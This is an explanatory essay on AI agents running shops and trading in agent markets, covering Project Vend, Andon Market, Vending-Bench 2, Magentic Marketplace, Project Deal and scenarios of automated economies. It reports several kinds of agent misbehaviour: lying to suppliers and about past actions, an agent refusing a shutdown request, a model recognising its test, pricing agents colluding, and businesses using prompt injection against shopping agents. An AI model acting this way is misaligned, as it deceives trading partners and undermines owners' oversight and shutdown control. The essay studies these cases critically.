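Delaware's trial has not begun, but AI agents have managed real shops since 2025, inside ordinary companies with human owners. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how well AI agents run a business for months at a time. It has put them in charge of vending machines, a gift shop and a café. Its founders have a reason to present the results favourably, because they want other firms to use the company's software, but its reports describe many failures.

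### Project Vend

In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops Claude, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad where customers paid. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model was instructed to make a profit and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also described the model as the owner of the business, although it legally owned nothing.

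The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web and send emails, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, posed as the wholesaler. The shop had no independent suppliers because Claudius's email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

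Claudius quickly found unusual products, such as a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, and turned down requests for harmful substances. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a refrigerator where staff could get it for free. Its steepest loss came after somebody asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and it bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

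Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It gave Anthropic's employees 25 per cent off, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99 per cent of its customers. A shop that takes a quarter off nearly every sale has to mark up its goods by a third to recover their cost. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

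Its strangest failure began on 31 March, when it referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting at which somebody had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

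Anthropic thought the commercial mistakes more likely happened because Claude's training to be helpful made it give in to customers too easily, and because Claudius had poor tools for keeping track of customers and past decisions.

### Better tools and an unhelpful boss

The second phase roughly tested these explanations. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a shop run by newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers paid more and waited longer, but weeks with losses became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales before costs, according to its *Safety Report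 August 2025* (2025).

The models, tools and instructions all changed during this phase, and Anthropic's staff grew tired of pushing for discounts, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Anthropic thought the required checks were among the most useful changes.

It was less impressed by the boss it had given Claudius, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve all financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots,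 as the members of a board made up of copies of one AI could be expected to do. A third agent, which only designed and sold merchandise, was more useful, perhaps because it had a separate job.

Some of the remaining mistakes could have broken the law. An engineer proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions for January. The engineer would buy 400 pounds of onions directly. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the market price was higher than the agreed price, and the engineer would pay the shop if it was lower. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them about a 1958 law that bans such contracts for onions. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum.

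Outsiders did more damage when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists run the same experiment in their newsroom with $1,000. The agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, doubted that humans could run Anthropic's vending machine much better (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no accounts to support this, but a test at Fortune magazine suggests that the agents had become harder to fool. About 25 editors and reporters asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to order firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff. But dozens of simultaneous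 requests overwhelmed it. It lost some orders, recorded others as bought when it had not bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived just in time.

### Andon Market

On 1 April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). It designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and chose the stock, which included candles, board games and books about the dangers of AI. It found painters on the review site Yelp and briefed them by phone.

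The founders had to sign the three-year lease themselves, and Moneywise reports that their staff still approve significant purchases. The shop's website, Andon Market, nevertheless advertises the shop as "AI-owned" and lists Luna as its owner. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults "the Board" when it gets stuck. The post's examples of these decisions include orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. This is compatible with Moneywise's account if Luna handles small decisions alone and people check the large ones.

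Luna at first made ordinary mistakes for a new shopkeeper, such as ordering too many kinds of scented candle (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026) and scheduling too few staff for busy weekends. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that Luna also made false statements about what it had done, watched its employees and, because of a system error, tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. Software wrote the entry, so it is weaker evidence than the operators' own admissions.

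Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. The rent is $7,500 a month, and Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

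That target looks too low if it refers to sales. The website lists 56 opening hours a week. If one clerk covers them all at $20 an hour, wages come to about $4,850 a month, and rent and wages together come to $12,350. Sales of $500 a day would bring in about $15,000 a month, leaving $2,650 for stock, electricity and the AI. The target makes more sense as what the shop must earn after paying for the goods.

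Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left by mid-September, and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. The full loss was probably larger than $40,000, since rent alone would have come to about $41,000 by then and the clerk in our example would have cost another $27,000. If sales didn't even cover the AI, they can't have covered these too, so Andon Labs must have been paying some of the bills with other money. It does not appear to have announced a profit or a closure since.

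We can't judge from these losses how good a manager Luna is, because nobody ran a similar shop under a human manager. A gift shop paying that much rent might have lost money under anyone. The New York Times also put the shop on its front page in April, so some visitors probably came to see the AI. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. If that is even partly right, the company may accept losses that would make an ordinary owner replace the manager or close the shop.

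### Working for Luna

Luna advertised for clerks online and interviewed applicants by phone or on video calls with its camera off. It did not always tell them that it was an AI. When one said he couldn't see its face, it replied that it did not have one. Accounts differ on whether it hired two people or three.

Andon Labs is their legal employer. It guarantees their pay and says nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company settle the wages. A clerk who was owed money could therefore claim it from Andon Labs, which is much better than having a claim against Luna.

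In August, Luna dismissed an employee for the first time. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and, according to SFGate, had also left the shop unattended and charged snacks to its credit card. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It warned the employee and arranged extra training but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Petersson told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

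The clerks' accounts also suggest a lenient manager. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, one says it was the easiest job he had ever had and describes Luna as "a damn near non-entity". In IEEE Spectrum, a clerk praises Luna's flexibility about time off. He sometimes ignores its requests to check something in the back room, to avoid leaving the shop floor empty. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

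This is weak evidence about AI employers in general. Luna's staff knew a human company backed their pay, and they worked under a model that Anthropic had trained to be agreeable. An owner who wanted a harsher manager could change the model's instructions or choose another model. The clerks could also ignore a bad instruction with little risk, and the same power to refuse restrains human companies.

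Luna has taken over one of the clerks' tasks. To buy a drink, SFGate's reporter had to pick up a telephone and order it from Luna, which first misheard the brand Olipop as "lollipop". The clerk stood at the counter but was not allowed to make the sale.

### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs also compares many models under the same conditions in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500 and one vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The model must pay $2 a day for the machine's location, and the test ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers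 demand refunds.

In an earlier version, some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which it rarely recovered, according to Steel.dev. The best models now work steadily through the whole year. These are average balances at the end, to the nearest $100:

| Model | Balance after a simulated year |
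|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in February 2026 | $8,000 |

The top score roughly doubled in nine months. The order near the top is less certain, because Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's score a margin of about $1,074 either way, which is more than its gap to first place. The models can be cheap to run. Fees for the year were $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra, whereas at Andon Market the AI costs more than the shop takes in.

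Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so the best model earns about a quarter of that. This is hard to reconcile with Petersson's remark that humans could hardly do better. The estimate may describe a nearly ideal strategy that few human shopkeepers would find, and the machine in Anthropic's office may be too small a business for anyone to improve much.

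Newer models are not always better at this. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came twelfth. It recognised the test and recalled details from a paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. It treated supplier closures and customer complaints as possible traps. It also placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for its goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. Even so, a model that can recognise a simulation may manage a real shop differently.

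Claudius lost money because it was too kind to customers, but some recent models make money by lying. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The rival matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than either model and did not lie, so a model can score well without lying.

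The instructions may encourage it, though, because they tell the model that only its final bank balance counts. A real supplier who found out could stop selling to the shop or sue its owner. Andon Labs' list of complications also includes no shoplifters, late employees, landlords or inspectors, and a model restocks the machine by issuing a command. Petersson told Fortune that Andon Labs' agents do best in simple businesses like vending, and that contractors, baristas and city regulators make the café and the shop harder to run. High scores in the simulation are therefore better evidence that a model can buy and price goods than that it can manage a shop with people in it.

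### Attempts to hand over more

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, is a more demanding business than the vending machines. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. That is an achievement if Mona arranged the working conditions itself, but it is unclear from Fortune's report how much the people at Andon Labs did.

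In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its software that lets anyone hand a business over to AI agents with access to email, phone and banking. It opened as a research preview with a waiting list. Locus, another start-up, advertises an agent that finds products to sell, makes video ads and handles payments. Its product description is weak evidence that any of its customers make money. Nobody appears to have published accounts showing a profit at a business where an AI clearly does more than Luna does.

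Petersson estimated in June that AI could already run a vending business without people, but would need about two years to replace a company like Walmart and about five years for health care. He expected the main threat to established firms to come from new companies with almost no human staff. Tests by Epoch AI, a research group, give a reason for caution about the near term. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the group tried six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

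### What better models would not change

| | Who owns | Who decides | Who works | Who buys | Who answers when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | The companies behind the test | Claudius; a person checks purchases | Andon Labs' staff | Mostly Anthropic's staff | The companies behind the test |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Luna; people approve large purchases and dismissals | Clerks and contractors; Luna takes orders | Shoppers | Andon Labs |
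| Vending-Bench 2 | An imaginary company | The model | Nobody; commands move the stock | Simulated customers | Nobody |

Many of the failures in these shops happened because the models weren't capable enough. Claudius forgot what it had promised, and Luna lost its own attendance policy and could not tell an electrical cover from a coaster. Newer models may already have overcome some of these limits. Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, and Andon Labs could switch it to a stronger model without changing anything else about the shop.

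A stronger model still could not sign the lease. Luna is not a legal person, so its credit card draws on Andon Labs' money, and any debt from the loan it applied for would have been the company's. Delaware's draft would let an agent sign for a company it managed, and Pion lets agents use a bank account, but the property would still belong to the company or its owner. Luna also needs somebody to carry boxes and unlock the door, which robots might eventually do but a better language model alone could not.

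The AI's ability is hard to judge because the owners can intervene. When Andon Labs refuses an unwise purchase, the shop avoids the loss, so its results don't show the AI's mistake. Andon Labs also prompted Luna when it failed to act on its attendance policy. The shop's results therefore depend partly on human supervision, and Luna alone would probably have done worse.

Andon Labs can also switch Luna off without Luna's cooperation. At Fortune, a member of staff asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and it refused. That was not necessarily a fault, since a shop should not close because a customer tells it to, and Andon Labs was still able to end the test. An owner's power to switch off an agent depends on controlling the account and the computers it runs on.

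## Markets in which AIs buy and sell

Luna, the AI agent that runs Andon Market, sells to people who walk into the store. If those people sent software to shop for them, the buyers and the seller would all be AI agents. Like any market, this one would need prices that carry information about what goods are worth, a reason for buyers to trust what sellers tell them, a way for both sides to enforce a deal, and competition among sellers to keep buyers from paying too much. Financial markets offer the oldest evidence on whether software can meet these needs, because programs have traded with one another there for decades.

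### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:40 p.m. in New York on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down about 4 per cent for the day. Within seven minutes it was down about 9 per cent, according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010), which regulate American securities and derivatives. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the fall briefly wiped out about $1 trillion in market value.

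In their final report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*, regulators blamed the crash on a single large sale on a day when investors were nervous. A mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index, so the seller gains when shares fall. The company used a program that sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

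1. The program started selling at 2:32. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and keep very little. Other traders bought the contracts and sold the underlying shares, which spread the pressure to the stock market.
2. The fast traders soon ran short of outside buyers and began reselling contracts to one another. The official report called this a "hot-potato" effect, as Mother Jones (2010) quoted it.
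3. The reselling raised the volume of trade, so the program sold faster. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, 9 per cent is 900. If resales double the volume to 20,000, the program sells 1,800, although nobody new wants to buy.
4. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the price fell by more than 5 per cent. Orders to buy shrank to under 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.
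5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders, but no sale went through. Prices steadied after the pause and then recovered.

Individual shares fared worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

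The program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts, but much of that trading was the same contracts being resold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell, and nothing obliged them to keep buying. The fast traders and slower middlemen together never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, while 75,000 were for sale. They could resell contracts very quickly, but the market could not recover without buyers who wanted to keep them.

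People then wrote rules to slow the machines down. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that a share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5 per cent band and an average of $100, no trade is allowed below $95 or above $105. If the price does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A one-day fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 normally stops the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes it for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) records four market-wide halts in March 2020.

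The bands seem to work. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), which made them permanent, cites evidence that over 90 per cent of the episodes in which a price reached its limit ended in less than five seconds. The SEC also accepted that too narrow a band can stop a price from responding to real news. People decide how much of each risk to accept, although computers apply the limits.

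### How pricing programs can learn not to compete

Suppose Ruth's bakery and one rival sell the same loaf, which costs each of them 2 to make. Each week, a hundred customers buy one loaf each from whichever seller is cheaper, and split evenly if the prices are equal. If both charge 6, each sells 50 loaves and makes a weekly profit of 200.

Ruth could charge 5 and win every customer. The rival might then charge 3 for two weeks, which Ruth would have to match, before both went back to 6.

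| Ruth's profit | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 6 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Ruth charges 5 and the rival does nothing | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Ruth charges 5 and the rival responds | 300 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 600 |

Undercutting earns Ruth an extra 100 in the first week and costs her 150 in each of the next two. If she values next week's money at a fraction δ of this week's, undercutting is profitable only if 100 is more than 150δ + 150δ². That requires δ to be below about 0.46, and few bakers are that impatient. Undercutting would be even less attractive against a program that responded within the hour, because she would get only an hour of extra sales.

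If Ruth and her rival had agreed on 6 over the telephone, they would have formed an illegal cartel. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, investigated whether two programs could end up in the same place without any agreement. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged recently. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each round it corrects one entry:

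new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience. Suppose Ruth's program estimates that undercutting is worth 2,100, with α at 0.1 and δ at 0.9. It undercuts and earns 300, but its best option in the price war that follows is worth only 1,700. The estimate falls to 0.9 × 2,100 + 0.1 × (300 + 0.9 × 1,700), or 2,073. If this keeps happening, the estimate will fall toward 1,830. Keeping its price at 6 is worth 2,000, so the program learns to stop undercutting without being told about cartels.

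Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of their simulated market. The programs generally settled on prices a little below what a monopolist would charge and well above the competitive level. When one program undercut the other, its rival punished it for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Three or four sellers colluded less than two did, but still substantially. The punishments are evidence of collusion because earlier researchers had found high prices even among programs with no memory, which could not have punished anyone and had probably failed to learn.

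The programs learned slowly, however, and needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take about 820 years to complete 300,000 rounds, while one that changed them every minute would take seven months.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in a real market, German petrol stations. They inferred from price patterns which stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. Calvano and colleagues warn that competition law would usually miss this kind of collusion, because the law targets explicit agreements. Drivers would pay more even though no human or company had made an illegal agreement.

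Language models remove the long training period. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) credits Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer with the first experiment on whether such models collude when they set prices. Their agents soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much more. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which firms run by language models divided a market without exchanging messages, each concentrating on different products.

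Collusion may be harder to sustain outside the laboratory, where sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which the less patient of two sellers, perhaps one short of cash, has more to gain from undercutting, so high prices tend to break down. The same reasoning suggests that collusion would be easier if most sellers used copies of one model and gave them similar instructions. Collusion could also harm financial markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies trading programs that learn by trial and error. If such programs learned to hold back from trading on their information, share prices would reflect less of it.

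### A simulated market with agents on both sides

Companies can now build shopping and sales agents from ready-made parts. Anthropic released a blueprint for both in September 2026, according to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026). Less is known about how such agents treat each other, and most of the evidence comes from simulations.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a market they built at Microsoft in which 100 customers and 300 businesses each had an AI agent. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. A customer might want empanadas from a restaurant with free parking. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one. The researchers valued a correct order at twice its average price and anything else at zero. If the order usually cost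 $20, it was worth $40, so a customer who paid $18 for it gained $22. A customer who paid $15 at a restaurant without parking lost $15.

When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they were shown.

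The agents also strongly tended to take the first offer. They chose it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and seldom chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, it was 4.5 times. This is harmless if all the offers are equally good, but otherwise a restaurant can gain more by replying a second sooner than by improving its food or cutting its prices. Restaurants would then compete on speed, as trading firms do.

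The researchers also made some businesses cheat. These businesses claimed awards they had never won, invented satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at other restaurants. Some used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did not, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the cheating business.

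All these models are more than a year old, and the best of them already resisted manipulation well, so current agents probably do better. The simulation also left out repeat business, which protects buyers in real markets, so a restaurant that cheated customers could not lose their future orders or its reputation. But agents that learn from experience could also make things worse. *Institutional AI* describes work in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents. For example, if agents favour whatever is at the top of the list, then even without a deal between them, the platform can charge more for that position and the seller can raise its price to cover the fee, at the customer's expense.

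### A stronger agent gets a better price

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods for people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised and haggled on Slack for a week without checking back with anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that got a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

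Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one version counted. In two of the others, it randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

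People who got worse deals did not notice. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who were represented once by each model in the mixed runs, 11 preferred what Haiku, the weaker model, got them. Instructions to bargain hard made no measurable difference to the results, so people with a weak agent could not make up for it by asking it to be tougher.

Competition between agents protects customers by letting them leave a bad agent for a better one, so it protects them only weakly if they can't tell which kind they have. A 12 or 13 per cent disadvantage on everything a household buys would be a serious loss, and if better agents cost more, the loss would fall mainly on people who couldn't afford them.

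The experiment was a weak test of trust because the traders were colleagues who had volunteered. A seller who kept the bicycle would have had to face the buyer at work. Even in this friendly setting, one agent falsely claimed it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home. The lie did no damage in a conversation about borrowing a dog, but a buyer could not safely rely on an agent that made up details about a used car.

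### Paying and enforcing

Suppose Ruth's agent orders flour from a mill's agent. The mill needs to know that Ruth has agreed to pay. Google developed a payment system for such cases with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Bansal and colleagues report that it relies on digitally signed "Mandates", which record what a customer has authorised. Ruth could sign one allowing her agent to spend up to 500 on flour this week, and the mill's agent could check it before accepting the order. If her agent then ordered 5,000 worth, the record would help to settle who should bear the loss.

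The money would still come from Ruth's bank account or card. Agents can also pay in digital currency, and some began trading this way in late 2024 on Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain service, according to *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Neither method ensures that the mill delivers. Like Leibo and colleagues, Chaffer and colleagues worry that an agent could escape its debts by coming back under a new name, so they would give each agent an identity it could not transfer or discard. Online tribunals would settle disputes quickly enough for software, and their rulings would follow the agent across platforms.

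That could work well for small claims if both sides had paid a deposit. Suppose the mill's agent had left 300 with a program on a blockchain, and the tribunal found that the flour never arrived. The program could pay Ruth the 300 at once. But if she had lost 2,000 in sales, the tribunal could not seize the mill's lorries to pay the rest. She would have to go to a human court and sue the company that owned the mill.

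### How far to seal the market off

An agent market could also harm people who had never used it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, compares such markets by how they begin and how "permeable" they are. People may design a market deliberately, or it may emerge by accident as they adopt agents. It is permeable to the extent that it and the human economy affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and highly permeable market to emerge by accident unless somebody intervenes. Something like the flash crash could then spread from that market to people's savings and jobs.

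Having agents pay one another in a separate currency could contain the damage. Suppose Ruth converts 200 into credits that her agent uses to buy data and computing time. If the credits become worthless, she loses 200 and the bakery opens as usual. But if her agent can draw on the bakery's bank account to buy more credits as they fall, she could lose the business. The separate currency protects her only if somebody limits how much money can be exchanged for credits. Tomašev and colleagues suggest human oversight of these exchanges.

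They don't recommend sealing the market, because it would then be useless. An agent that could spend only credits accepted by other agents could not get Ruth any flour. No single firm can decide how permeable the market will be, since that depends on what all the others do. A firm that gave its agents free access to its bank account might win business from cautious rivals, who would then be tempted to copy it. Regulators could impose price bands on shares because the trades went through exchanges they already supervised, but deals that agents make by email or through thousands of websites don't pass through any central point.

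Tomašev and colleagues also want to use these markets to share things out more fairly, drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would receive the same number of credits, and their agents would bid for scarce resources such as computing time. If two people wanted the same holiday flat, one agent could let the other have it in return for credits, then spend them on something its user cared about more. The result would be fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

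Project Deal suggests that equal budgets would not be enough. All 69 people started with $100, but those with the stronger model still did better, a problem Tomašev and colleagues foresaw. An auction with this problem could still pass Dworkin's test, because people who don't realise they have overpaid may not envy anyone.

### What people still supply

| | Who owns | Who decides | Who works | Who buys | Who answers when something goes wrong |
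|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini trading in 2010 | Funds and trading firms | Programs that follow their owners' rules | Programs and the people who maintain them | Investors and trading firms | The firms, under rules the regulators approve |
| Magentic Marketplace | Imaginary businesses | AI agents | Nobody | Simulated customers | Nobody |
| Project Deal | Anthropic's employees | AI agents | AI agents haggle; employees deliver | Anthropic's employees | The employees and Anthropic |
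| A market with its own credits | The people and firms behind the agents | AI agents, within a budget | AI agents | AI agents, for their users | Undecided |

AI agents can already find a seller, ask questions, bargain and close a deal more cheaply than people can. They can also set prices, though not always competitive ones. Software could provide some of the trust between them, since a program can verify a signature or look up a trading record faster than a person can. But a signature is worth something to a seller only because a bank will pay or a court will make the buyer pay. When trading programs went wrong in 2010, people at the exchanges decided which sales to cancel, and no program in the market had the authority to do that.

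Agents also need a person who wants something. The agent for the man with two snowboards bargained competently, but it had interviewed him for less than ten minutes, and nobody had told it that he already owned a snowboard. The agent that came closest to being a customer itself in the experiment belonged to an employee called Mikaela, who told it to buy itself a present for under $5. It bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3, but the money and the permission came from her. Staff now keep the balls in Anthropic's office on Claude's behalf.

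## Could production continue with no human buyers?

The AI agents in today's shops and markets work for people who want something. Some writers think firms could eventually do without these people too, and keep mining, building and trading for one another.

### The ascended economy

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes one way production could continue with no human buyers. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, and the chief executive wants a yacht. A parent eventually buys one of the cars to take a child to soccer practice.

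In Alexander's example, a battery company replaces its inventor with a program that designs better batteries, then its workers with robots, and then its chief executive with superintelligent software. Each step raises profits. Later an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between factories. If the same happened everywhere, the economy would still open mines, build railways and report growth, but Alexander thought it would be "utterly pointless".

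Replacing the workers makes somebody richer, but nobody gains when the parent stops buying cars, so the loss of human buyers needs a different explanation. Alexander imagined one firm that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses the robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product instead of money, so the two could keep growing whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots.

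He did not expect anyone to set this up deliberately. The first companies had to sell to humans, the next ones sold to those companies, and a human had to supply the original capital. He therefore thought people would remain the "stockholders of last resort" unless a loop formed by accident. His example of an accident was two pricing programs that drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. This is weak evidence for a loop of producers, because the programs only reacted to each other's prices and produced nothing.

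People could also lose control through many small distortions. If a hundred firms stand between a mine and a consumer, and each meets 99 per cent of the next one's needs, only about 37 per cent of what the consumer wants gets through to the mine.

Alexander did not think the future would look like this. He expected superintelligent AI to transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

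### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave competition a larger role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that refuse fall behind. Automated companies do business fastest with one another, so firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly among themselves, eventually forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

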